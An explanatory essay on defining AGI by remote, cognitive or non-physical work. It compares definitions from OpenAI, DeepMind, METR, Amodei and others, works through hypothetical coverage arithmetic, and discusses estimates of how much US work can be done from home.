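# Defining AGI by remote or purely cognitive work

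## Work-based definitions of AGI and how physical work dropped out of them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, rather than limited to one task such as playing chess. Researchers haven't agreed on how broad those abilities must be. Some look at how a system learns, and others at whether it can pass for a human in conversation. Another common approach counts a system as AGI once it can do enough of the work people are paid to do.

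Work is an appealing measure of AGI because economists already count jobs, and because people outside the field care about AGI largely for its effect on jobs. Some work-based definitions cover all work, including roofing and nursing, but many recent ones cover only work that a person can do on a computer, from home, or with the mind alone. An AI could meet one of these narrower definitions without being able to do physical work.

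### The September 2026 claims

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, briefed reporters. Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model", according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide for themselves. He was vaguer about what AGI meant, calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the same briefing, according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In an interview just before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

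Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Huang also had a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

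The AGI Society, a research association, then reviewed both men's statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and objected that neither had specified "a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold for AGI". That seems right, since reporters had to supply the definition themselves and picked different ones. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, measured the claim against OpenAI's founding Charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. On the same day, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Both wordings are OpenAI's own, but the second, which appears in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, does not mention work. Anyone checking Brockman's claim would first have had to choose between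 them.

OpenAI's evidence consisted entirely of tasks done on a computer. Astra fills out forms, edits spreadsheets and updates customer records. It scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, against 65.7% for an earlier OpenAI model, Franzen reported. It can lay out a printed circuit board in design software and build an animated car transmission. It also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that an agent must work out without instructions, but the group behind that benchmark said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", as quoted in the Australian Computer Society's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. These results bear on whether Astra can do office work, but not on whether it could do a roofer's work. Whether that matters depends on the definition of AGI.

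### Denominator, boundary and pass mark

Every work-based definition has three parts, stated or implied. In a hypothetical hospital, the staff work 1,000 paid hours a week.

The **denominator** is the total amount of work used to calculate AI's share. If all the work the hospital pays for counts, the denominator is 1,000 hours.

The **boundary** is the rule that decides whether a job or task belongs in the denominator. If the rule is "only work that a person could do from home", the denominator includes billing, scheduling and reading scans but excludes washing patients, drawing blood and mopping floors. Suppose that leaves 300 hours.

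The **pass mark** is the share of the remaining work that AI must be able to do before the milestone counts as reached: "most" of it, 90%, 99%. The share that AI can actually do, to whatever standard the definition sets, is its coverage:

coverage = work inside the boundary that AI can do ÷ all work inside the boundary

Now suppose an AI system can do 270 of the hospital's hours, all of them desk work. With the work-from-home boundary its coverage is 270 ÷ 300, or 90%. With no boundary it is 270 ÷ 1,000, or 27%. If the pass mark is "most", the first definition says AGI is here and the second says it is a long way off, although the AI and the hospital are the same in both cases. (The numbers are made up, but the arithmetic isn't: a tight enough boundary can turn almost any level of ability into a pass.)

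METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines AGI in its briefing *AGI* as AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". The definition explicitly states its denominator (work), its boundary ("non-physical") and its pass mark ("the vast majority", done "at an expert level"), though each of these choices can be disputed.

Work is automatable if AI could do it, and automated once AI does it. Careless definitions confuse the two, though years can pass between them while firms buy the software, regulators approve it and customers get used to it. METR's briefing also lists definitions based on economic results rather than tasks, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. Only AI that people are already using can meet those definitions.

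### Early yardsticks had bodies in them

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes the list. Two of the five items, greasing a car and having a fight, need a body, and Minsky evidently saw no reason to put them in a separate category. Astra, by comparison, can draw a transmission but has shown no sign of being able to grease a car.

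A machine passes the "coffee test", which people often attribute to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, if it can walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The test seems purely physical, and its appeal is that any adult can pass it even though it requires a surprising range of abilities. The machine has to find the kitchen, recognise a coffee maker it has never seen, guess which cupboard has the mugs and avoid breaking anything. A writer for the Foresight Institute's *AI* doubted that any robot at the time could come close to passing, "much less the full Nilsson Test".

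That harder test came from Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research. In 2005 he argued that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated", and he called for systems that could learn "any of the thousands of jobs that humans can perform". His test covers paid work of every kind, but the two phrases set different thresholds. Automating a little over half of tasks would satisfy "most of the tasks", while "any of the thousands of jobs" requires close to 100%, since a system would fail if there were one job it could not learn. Later definitions have the same problem with "most" and "any".

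Nilsson clearly included manual work, though. In his lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), he showed students 22 jobs from a public list of more than 1,500 and asked whether machines could do them. The jobs include computer programmer, paralegal and proofreader, but also roofer's helper, dishwasher, farm worker, hand packer and small engine repairer. By a rough count, eight of the 22 are plainly manual. A few others, such as security guard and tour guide, involve little heavy labour but normally require someone to be on site. Excluding "physical" work is therefore different from excluding "in-person" work, and a definition that mentions only one leaves it unclear whether some jobs count.

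Nilsson's test had some official standing among people who used the term AGI. A dozen researchers who had been trying to draw up a roadmap for the field, partly at a 2009 workshop in Tennessee, adopted it as their goal. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) argues that human abilities are so varied that a fine-grained measure is practically impossible, so a blunt target has to do. Its milestones follow child development and begin with infants learning to reach, grasp and walk, yet it describes the endpoint as "the full breadth of cognitive and intellectual abilities". The article doesn't remark on the difference between this mental endpoint and the goal of doing all paid work, perhaps because nobody at the time expected a system to achieve one without the other.

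Some early tests of machine intelligence required no physical ability. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, which Nilsson's slides put beside the employment test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. AI researchers therefore had no early consensus that intelligence required a body. It is more accurate to say that people who defined machine intelligence by work originally meant work in general and have since come to mean only part of it.

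### Moravec's paradox

Much of what people find easy is hard for machines, and vice versa. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in 1988. A computer can instantly do calculations that would take a person years, while most robots struggle to fold laundry or turn a doorknob. Moravec argued that seeing, balancing and grasping feel effortless because our ancestors evolved these abilities over hundreds of millions of years. Formal reasoning is a recent ability, which we use badly and with conscious effort. So our sense of which tasks are difficult is a poor guide to which tasks a machine will master first.

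Because of this paradox, the jobs that seem least demanding, such as dishwashing and roofing, may be the last to be automated. Excluding them from the work that a definition of AGI counts could therefore bring the milestone closer without any change in the AI.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term AGI caught on around 2000 among researchers who wanted to return to building broad, humanlike machines. They felt that their colleagues had settled for narrow systems like the chess computer Deep Blue. When it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, she said, common definitions stopped including physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. By 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind were grading systems on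 their range of "nonphysical tasks".

Mitchell's account is one expert's reading of the history, and it leaves out another possible cause. Physical work may have dropped out of the definitions because language models got good and people tend to define a goal by whatever is advancing fastest. The two explanations are compatible, and the sequence of definitions fits both.

The case for leaving out physical work is stronger for definitions of AGI based on intelligence than for those based on work. Someone who is paralysed from the neck down has lost no intelligence, so it seems odd to deny that a machine is intelligent because it has no hands. But a work-based definition is meant to measure how much of what people do for a living a machine could take over, and that includes manual work. A definition that relies on the economic importance of work but excludes the manual part is open to the charge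 of inconsistency.

It doesn't help that people have both raised and lowered the standard for AGI. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, for decades the field redefined what set humans apart from machines each time a program beat people at something, and now the leading AI companies are trying to remove the distinction. He adds that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions. Forrester complains instead that sceptics have raised the standard, citing Marcus, who now judges AGI by ten requirements, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

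### The Charter's open wording

The best-known work-based definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter did not list tasks or exclude any kind of work. Read literally, its definition counts the same range of work as Nilsson's, including physical jobs such as plumbing, because they are economically valuable.

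It is unclear whether OpenAI now reads the Charter that way. Brockman based his welcome to the AGI era on a model that operates software, which fits a definition limited to computer work, or the "smarter than humans" wording, better than it fits the Charter as written. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive restated the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but did not say what AGI is (Altman, 2026).

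The Charter also gives no unit for measuring "most", and counting jobs, hours, tasks or wages gives different answers. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37% of US jobs can be done entirely from home, so an AI that mastered all of those jobs but no others would fall short of "most" on a simple count of all jobs. If the definition covered only remote jobs, the same AI would score 100%.

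"Outperform humans" is also ambiguous. The comparison could be with the average worker in the job or the best one, and outperforming could mean doing better work or merely cheaper work. "Economically valuable work" could mean the work of 2018 or whatever people are still paid to do when the test is run. Under the second reading, a task stops counting once machines take it over and people no longer earn money from it, so an AI could automate tasks for a long time without ever meeting the definition.

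This vagueness had financial consequences for years because AGI was a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Siegler notes that Brockman told reporters in September that the term no longer has that role. Governments have begun to refer to AGI in strategies and policies, and Mitchell points out that different definitions could change how those policies apply. If the drafters of a rule that takes effect "when AGI is reached" count all work, the rule may not apply until robots can do physical jobs. If they leave out physical and in-person work and count only what a person can do at a desk, software alone can trigger the rule, perhaps while most of the workforce is still doing jobs that no machine can do.

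## Deciding which work counts: remote, cognitive or done on a computer

People who leave physical work out of a definition of AGI draw the line in different places. Some exclude work that needs hands, others exclude any work that needs a person on site, and one large group of researchers listed mental abilities instead of sorting work. Commentators often treat the resulting definitions as one milestone, but they can give different results for the same job. A school teacher's work, for example, falls mostly inside some of these boundaries and entirely outside others.

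### The wordings in use

"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), grades AI systems by how well they perform and how many things they can do. To count as general, a system must handle a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. It becomes "Competent AGI" when it does most of those tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult. METR also refers to non-physical work, but to the "vast majority" of it, including "complex, months-long projects".

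The usual remote-work version comes from a 2023 debate, *AI Timelines*, in which Habryka asked three forecasters, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, when AI would be able to replace "99% of current fully remote jobs". Their median answers ranged from 4 to 40 years away. Habryka borrowed the question from a slide deck of Cotra's and warned that it was "very far from a perfect operationalization" of AI risk. The definition also depends on where people currently work. If an employer orders its programmers back to the office, their jobs are no longer fully remote, although the work hasn't changed. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* avoids this problem by counting whatever a person could do entirely from home with a computer, digital tools and an internet connection, regardless of where they work now.

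A third family of definitions is based on cognitive work. The forecasting company FutureSearch, in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, puts the milestone at "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". The author used this wording to put many forecasters on one chart and admits that for some of them it is "a bit of a stretch". The page is also inconsistent. Its headline refers to "all" cognitive labour, its definition to "most", and the chart's caption to labour that AI has "fully automated" rather than labour that is automatable. A similar definition, "90% of knowledge work jobs", came up in a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, where a reader asked whether a plumber does knowledge work.

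Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls his milestone "powerful AI" rather than AGI. He first described it in an earlier essay and repeated the description in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Powerful AI has "all the interfaces available to a human working virtually", such as text, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It outperforms the most capable people at whatever those interfaces allow, including ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, so the definition includes some physical work.

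Greg Brockman of OpenAI uses a narrower definition. Some months before Astra, he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that AGI would arrive within a couple of years in a form that could do "almost any intellectual task of how you use your computer". He put OpenAI at 70 to 80% of the way there and conceded that where to draw the line was more of a "vibe" than science. His description is some evidence of how OpenAI reads its Charter. Morris and colleagues had already guessed that the company did not mean to include robots, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weaker evidence now, since Brockman said in the same interview that OpenAI was continuing its video-model research for the sake of robotics, but his description of AGI still covers only tasks done on a computer.

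In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI by cognitive ability rather than by jobs, as an AI that can match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They break this into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points is AGI. They call this "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and say that the score does not directly predict automation.

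### Jobs or tasks

Anyone deciding which work counts must first choose whether to count whole jobs or the tasks within them. The remote-jobs question is about whole jobs, whereas "non-physical tasks" refers to parts of jobs.

In the hypothetical hospital from the previous section, 300 hours of weekly work could be done from home. Suppose billing and scheduling clerks, whose jobs are fully remote, do 100 of those hours. The other 200 are paperwork and phone calls done by nurses and doctors who spend the rest of the week on the wards. An AI that can do all of the clerks' work but none of the clinicians' desk work scores 100 ÷ 100 = 100% if only fully remote jobs count, and 100 ÷ 300, or about 33%, if all remote tasks count.

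The gap between counting tasks and counting whole jobs is large in real data too. Epoch AI used a language model to label every task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. About 34% of tasks could be done remotely, but only about 13% of occupations had five top tasks that could all be done remotely. Looking at only the top three tasks raised the figure to just 18%. So a rule that counts only fully remote jobs excludes a lot of desk work, because that work is part of jobs that also require being on site.

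### Ten jobs under four rules

No source sorts the ten jobs below, so the entries are judgements based on the wording of each definition. "Fully remote job" follows Epoch AI's reading, in which a job counts if a person could do all of it from home. "Part" means that some of the job's tasks count under the rule. The ability-based definition has no column because it doesn't sort jobs.

| Job | Non-physical tasks (Morris and colleagues, METR) | Fully remote job (Habryka) | Purely cognitive labour (FutureSearch) | Working virtually (Amodei) |
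|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | In | In | In | In |
| Call-centre agent | In | In | In | In |
| Psychotherapist | In | In, if video sessions count | In | In |
| Chief executive | In | Out | In | Mostly in |
| School teacher | Mostly in | Out | Mostly in | Part |
| Laboratory scientist | Part | Out | Part | Mostly in |
| Surgeon | Part | Out | Part | Part |
| Nurse | Part | Out | Part | Part |
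| Lorry driver | Mostly out | Out | Disputed | Out, unless the lorry accepts remote control |
| Plumber | Mostly out | Out | Mostly out | Mostly out |

Of the jobs compared, only the programmer's and the call-centre agent's clearly count as remote, cognitive and done on a computer. These are also the jobs people have in mind when they say AI has nearly reached AGI.

Whether a school teacher's job counts depends on the definition. Teaching is mostly talking, explaining and noticing which students are lost, none of which is physical in the ordinary sense, so it counts as cognitive work. But it usually happens in a room full of children, so a definition limited to remote work would have left it out, at least until schools closed in 2020 and teachers had to work from home.

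Like a teacher, a chief executive does some of the job in person, such as dinners and factory visits. A chief executive must also answer for what the company does. Brockman says of AI agents in general that if one breaks your website, the fault is yours, and that human accountability is a core part of the system. An AI might make every decision well and still be legally unable to fill the role. Morris and colleagues would treat that as an obstacle to deployment, not a gap in ability, because their definition depends only on what a system could do.

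Psychotherapy is hard to classify, even though it consists of conversation and much of it already happens over video. The Astral Codex Ten reader who asked about plumbers also said psychiatrists would be hard to replace, even with a robot "that says all the same things". If patients get better partly because a person is listening, a robot with better words still won't match a human therapist. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* sets aside tasks whose value depends on a human doing them, such as some kinds of art. That is sensible, but it adds an exclusion unrelated to bodies or location, and anyone drawing the boundary will have to say whether it covers therapy.

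Lorry driving is hard to classify. It takes little strength, but the driver has to see the road, predict what other drivers will do and react in time, and by most accounts those are mental abilities. If cognitive work means work that is hard because of the thinking and perceiving it requires, driving arguably counts. But few people who talk about "knowledge work" mean lorry driving. Morris and colleagues define cognitive tasks as "non-physical tasks", which excludes driving however much thinking it requires.

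Amodei's wording makes the biggest difference for the laboratory scientist. Pipetting is physical, so the non-physical and cognitive rules include only the designing, reading and writing, and the remote-job rule excludes the whole job. Amodei's definition lets the AI run equipment through a computer and tell a technician what to do next, so it includes much of the remaining work.

### Robots steered over the internet

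Amodei's boundary raises the question of how to classify work done by steering a machine from a distance. A worker at home who drives a warehouse robot in another country is literally working remotely, even though the job involves moving something heavy.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AGI should be able to operate a robot remotely. His definition of AGI covers whatever ambitious human adults can do, from founding companies to operating an unfamiliar teleoperated robot after very little practice. He points out that after a few hours, an adult can do all sorts of tasks through a cheap, makeshift remote-controlled machine. The operator only moves a joystick, so the skill can't be in the fingers. An AI that can't do the same with the same machine therefore lacks an ability that people have, and its lack of a body doesn't explain the failure.

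This seems right about ability, but it's a poor way to decide which jobs count, because the answer then depends on which robots are available. Suppose the hospital installs machines that let a person at home mop floors and move supplies, which together take 200 hours a week. The work that a person could do remotely rises from 300 hours to 500. If an AI handles 270 hours of desk work and can't steer the machines, its coverage drops from 90% to 54% (270 ÷ 500), even though the AI hasn't changed.

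Including physical work in a definition of AGI causes more trouble when the definition also sets a cost requirement. FutureSearch's definition requires AI to beat people on cost as well as quality and speed. If that requirement applied to mopping, and a robot cost $60 an hour to run while a cleaner cost $20, an AI that steered the robot perfectly would fail the test. The same AI would pass a few years later if robots became cheap enough, so the milestone could be reached without any progress in AI.

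Google DeepMind's newer framework has a similar problem. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a whole system, including any built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from what surrounds it. They admit that this has an awkward result, which is like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Their partial remedy is to give the human comparison group the same tools. This also works for robots, since having an AI and a person control the same machine measures the skill Byrnes cares about without differences in hardware affecting the result. But the comparison doesn't settle which machines to include when counting the total work, so a definition that counts teleoperated work also needs a dated list of eligible hardware.

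### People with earpieces and doctors on video

An AI can also act through a person. For example, it could talk a novice wearing an earpiece and a body camera through a plumbing repair. Amodei's definition covers this directly, since it includes giving directions to humans. It is unclear whether the AI has then done the plumber's job.

AI has done part of the work, and how much depends on whether we count hours or wages. Suppose a plumber earns $50 an hour and the novice $20. Counted in hours, AI has taken over nothing, because a person still spends the afternoon under the sink. Counted in wages, it has taken over $30 of every $50, or 60%, which is the premium customers paid for knowing what to do. Both figures are defensible, but the first is relevant to whether the economy still needs people and the second to whether it still needs plumbers.

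The example also favors the AI because it assumes that everything a plumber knows can be conveyed through an earpiece. That is doubtful, since soldering a joint takes practice as well as instructions, and some of the premium pays for that manual skill.

The clearest convention is probably to treat the AI like a person working remotely. A senior surgeon who advises a colleague by video is doing remote work, but the colleague who operates is not. An AI that gives the same advice should get credit only for the advice. Under this convention, plumbing doesn't count as remote work just because the plumber gets instructions through an earpiece.

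What counts as remote work can change over time, as medical consultations by video show. Epoch AI notes that doctors began seeing patients by video during the pandemic, and people accepted lower standards for remote services. The care may have been worse in ways that output statistics missed. Epoch AI's best guess is that this shift explains why Dingel and Neiman found so many more jobs that could be done from home than it did. Dingel and Neiman asked which jobs could move home in an emergency, whereas Epoch AI asked which work an AI with control of a computer might soon take over.

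A video consultation counts as remote work by a 2020 standard but perhaps not by a stricter one, so the answer can change without any new technology. The word "current" in the 2023 debate helps because it fixes the list of jobs on the day the question is asked. Without a date, the boundary shifts with what patients will accept.

### Why leave physical work out at all

Hendrycks and colleagues give the clearest reason for leaving out physical work. They want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors" (its motors and cameras), just as a person's intelligence doesn't depend on whether they are paralysed.

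Testing is easier too, since a computer task can run a thousand times overnight with no physical cleanup. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, add that a testable definition lets people compare forecasts, since two experts who disagree by a decade may be defining AGI differently. Adam Khoja helped write the ten-ability definition, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the point holds for any testable definition. The danger is that people will choose a definition to suit the tests that are easiest to run. Morris and colleagues warn against choosing measures because they are easy to automate or quantify, and ask for tasks that people value.

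Morris and colleagues give another reason for their own boundary: physical abilities "seem to be lagging behind" the others. On its face this is an odd argument, because slow progress on an ability is not a reason to leave it out of a definition. It also fits Melanie Mitchell's account, in which physical tasks fell out of the definitions once robots proved difficult. The argument is more reasonable as a point about timing. If software masters desk work years before robots can clean a house, a single milestone covering both would come too late to alert governments and workers when they need it. METR's briefing reflects that order, treating robots that can do virtually all physical tasks as something AGI might lead to.

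### The embodiment objection

Critics of the restriction often run several complaints together under the word "embodiment", meaning that an agent has a body and acts through it.

One objection to restricted definitions is that intelligence needs a body to develop. *A call for embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) presents AI that perceives, acts, remembers and learns in an environment as the next fundamental step towards AGI, in contrast with what it calls the static learning of language models. Morris and colleagues concede that a body may be needed to learn some mental tasks. But this objection concerns how to build AGI, not how to define it. If a machine needs a body to learn certain kinds of reasoning, bodiless machines will fail tests of that reasoning, and a restricted definition will correctly exclude them. The strong version of the objection has also looked weaker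 since 2024, as models without bodies have designed circuit boards and run office software.

A second complaint, for which critics have better evidence, is that skilled movement is itself part of intelligence. The ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of sixteen broad abilities from that tradition, including touch, smell, kinesthetic ability (the sense of one's own movement) and psychomotor ability (roughly, physical coordination). The AGI definition leaves out all four.

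The AGI definition deliberately leaves out bodily abilities. Two of the experts who co-wrote it knew that human abilities include bodily ones: the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who is the source of the list of sixteen abilities, and Gary Marcus, who in 2022 proposed five tests for AGI, one of which was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

That choice is defensible, but cognitive ability is hard to separate from hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score, and their speed tests include how quickly and accurately the AI moves a mouse pointer. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten mental faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and the network. They do include motor control, which they define as the ability to control "a body or robotic actuators", but mention touch and smell only in passing because their importance for intelligence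 is unclear. So each group counts as cognitive something that the other leaves out as partly a matter of hardware. Three people, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, worked on both the Burnell framework and "Levels of AGI", which made physical tasks optional. "Cognitive" in a definition therefore doesn't always mean "non-physical", and its meaning can differ even between definitions from the same laboratory.

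Some versions of the objection are true by definition. The essay *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI* concedes that the answer depends on the definition, then adopts one under which AGI must equal or beat a human in every respect, which does require a body. Roboticists have recently made the point better by giving their goal its own name. *Physical AI* (2026) uses "Physical AGI" for a system that acts effectively across tasks, environments and different bodies, and learns what it lacks without being redesigned for each job. The requirement to work in different bodies goes beyond what we ask of human workers, who each have only one.

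The objection that matters most in practice is that much knowledge work happens partly in person, as Epoch AI's count of occupations shows, and the in-person part often makes the rest worth paying for. A site engineer's report is valuable because the engineer went to the site. Under a task-based boundary, an AI that can write the report but can't visit the site gets credit for the writing, even though the engineer's employer still needs the engineer.

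### Choosing a boundary by purpose

Todd advises picking a milestone based on what one expects to follow from it, instead of arguing about the word AGI. That seems the only sensible way to choose among these boundaries, since none is correct in general.

Ability-based definitions are best for comparing one model with the next because, unlike a count of jobs, they show which ability is missing. They are poor guides to employment, and Burnell and colleagues, who developed one, want separate tests on real workflows for predicting economic effects.

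Counting whole remote jobs as of a stated date suits a forecast or a bet well, because most people can tell whether a job requires being there in person, and there is little to dispute when an AI replaces the worker completely. However, these jobs are a small and somewhat unrepresentative part of the economy, with a high share of programmers and call-centre workers.

Someone who wants to know when AI will start to earn serious money, or put pressure on office wages, should count remote tasks instead. Todd uses a milestone of this sort: AI does most economically important remote tasks for no more than a skilled person would cost. He expects this to bring in huge revenues that would pay for further AI research. A law or contract that has to apply to real firms should probably also count remote tasks, provided the drafters attach a dated list and say whether video consultations and remotely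 steered robots count. "Non-physical" and "cognitive" are weaker choices for that purpose, because a court would have to decide whether a lorry driver's work qualifies.

Amodei's boundary suits people worried about what an AI could bring about in the world. He points out that people already do plenty for someone they have never met, so an AI without a body may still get things done by asking, paying or ordering people to do them. This breadth makes the boundary a bad measure of labour, because almost any job falls partly inside it once the AI may instruct whoever does the work.

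A definition of AGI restricted to remote or cognitive work can't tell us when the economy will stop needing human workers. Todd's milestone for that point includes robotic manipulation and requires AI to do most economically important tasks more efficiently than people. Cotra has since proposed a more drastic milestone, "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems that could keep growing their own population if every human died. She discusses it in Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Those systems would need to make their own spare parts, which can't be done remotely.

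## Measuring the share of work that counts and setting the pass mark

Once a boundary defines which work counts, the amount of that work still has to be estimated. US estimates range from about a tenth of workers to about two-thirds of working hours, mostly because researchers counted different things and asked different questions about them. A milestone of "90% of the work inside the boundary" could therefore mean about 9% of US workers or nearly 60% of US working hours.

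Most of the estimates start from O\*NET, which lists 923 occupations and 18,796 tasks, along with workers' survey answers about their working conditions and activities. O\*NET does not record whether a job can be done from home, so researchers have to infer it.

### Dingel and Neiman's 37%

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, inferred by elimination which jobs could be done at home. They wrote in April 2020, when governments were closing workplaces, and wanted to know how many people could keep working.

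They picked 15 survey results, any one of which rules out doing an occupation entirely from home. Seven of them concern working conditions. An occupation is excluded if its average worker uses email less than once a month, spends most of the time walking or running, or spends most of it in protective equipment. It is also excluded if the average worker deals with violent people, risks infection, or risks minor burns, cuts, bites or stings at least once a week, or if most of its workers are outdoors every day.

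The other eight concern activities, and any one of them excludes the occupation if workers rate it as very important:

- general physical activity
- handling and moving objects
- controlling machines other than computers and vehicles
- operating vehicles or mechanised equipment
- dealing directly with the public
- repairing mechanical equipment
- repairing electronic equipment
- inspecting equipment, structures or materials

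If an occupation gets past all 15, it counts as one that people could do entirely from home. Dingel and Neiman then matched the list with official figures on employment and earnings in each occupation. These occupations account for 37% of US jobs and, assuming the same hours in every occupation, 46% of wages. On that assumption, the average job that could be done from home pays about 45% more than the average job that couldn't.

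The share varies a lot by place and occupation. It is 51% in San Jose and 28% in Cape Coral, Florida. All computer jobs count, compared with 5% of jobs for doctors, nurses and similar staff and no construction jobs.

Dingel and Neiman call the 37% an upper bound because they excluded only occupations with a feature that clearly rules out working from home, and ignored many features that merely make it difficult. They also cite an earlier survey in which the median worker thought only 6% of their job could feasibly be done from home. This is probably too low for the present purpose, because the workers answered before the pandemic, when they had not yet seen what employers could arrange.

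The oddest result is that, under the 15 conditions, 98% of America's 8.8 million teachers could work from home. Dingel and Neiman found this sensible while schools were teaching over video, and calculated that excluding teachers would lower the total by about six percentage points, to roughly 31%. By 2025 schools had reopened, and only 4.2% of people in education jobs worked all their hours from home, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

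Dingel and Neiman also tested the rule against their own judgement. Each of them went through the occupations by hand and scored them 0, 0.5 or 1, and they agreed with each other about 85% of the time. This gave 32% of jobs and 42% of wages. For a handful of occupations, the survey rule and the hand scores gave opposite answers:

- The survey rule excludes telephone operators, travel agents, fundraisers and tax examiners, presumably in several cases because they deal with the public.
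- It includes childcare workers, preschool teachers, ushers, couriers and mail clerks.

These mistakes partly cancel out in a lockdown estimate, but they cause problems in a definition of AGI. The definition would exclude answering telephones, a job very well suited to a language model. It would also include looking after toddlers, so an AI without a body could never do all the work on the list.

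The share is lower in poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman applied their US classification to 85 other countries and found shares above 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom and below 25% in Mexico and Turkey. Their method probably overstates the share in the poorest countries, because the same occupation can involve different work there. A separate study they cite used surveys of workers in ten developing economies and found shares between 5% and 23%. It found roughly 5% for Ghana, compared with 14% under the US-based method. A definition that refers to "work" without naming a country is ambiguous, since the same AI could cover two-fifths of jobs in Sweden and a twentieth in Ghana.

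In 2009 Alan Blinder used O\*NET to rate how easily firms could move each US occupation abroad. The Economics Observatory's *What has coronavirus taught us about working from home?*, which Dingel and Neiman wrote later in the pandemic, treats his work as a forerunner of theirs. But some jobs that firms can move abroad, such as textile manufacturing, can't be done from home. Blinder's measure would therefore include factory work, which restricted definitions are meant to exclude.

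### From whole jobs to single tasks

Matthew Barnett, whose task count for Epoch AI is described in the previous section, preferred tasks to jobs because automation rarely eliminates a whole occupation at once and instead gradually expands the set of tasks machines can do. GPT-4o labelled the tasks, and Barnett checked a small random sample by hand. He found that 34% of tasks fell inside the boundary, but only 13% of occupations had all of their top five tasks inside it, and 18% had all of their top three.

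Some arithmetic shows how these figures fit together. If remote tasks were scattered across occupations at random, the chance that all of an occupation's top three were remote would be 0.34³, or about 4%. For the top five it would be 0.34⁵, or about 0.5%. If remote tasks instead belonged only to pure desk jobs, both figures would be 34%. The real figures lie in between. So remote tasks do cluster in desk jobs, but a large number of them belong to people who also have to be somewhere in person. (This treats an occupation's most important tasks as no more or less remote than the rest, which is only roughly true.)

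Barnett attributes the gap with Dingel and Neiman's 37% to the looser standards of the pandemic. That is plausible for teachers and doctors, but two differences in method probably contribute too.

Dingel and Neiman counted workers, while Barnett counted occupations. Barnett's write-up mistakenly describes Dingel and Neiman's 37% as a share of occupations. Counting occupations gives astronomers as much weight as customer service agents, so the two studies' percentages could differ even if both had labelled every occupation identically.

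The two tests also have opposite defaults. Dingel and Neiman kept an occupation unless something ruled it out, whereas Barnett dropped it unless every top task passed. A job that is mostly talking to people in a room can easily pass all of Dingel and Neiman's conditions and still fail Barnett's test because of a single task.

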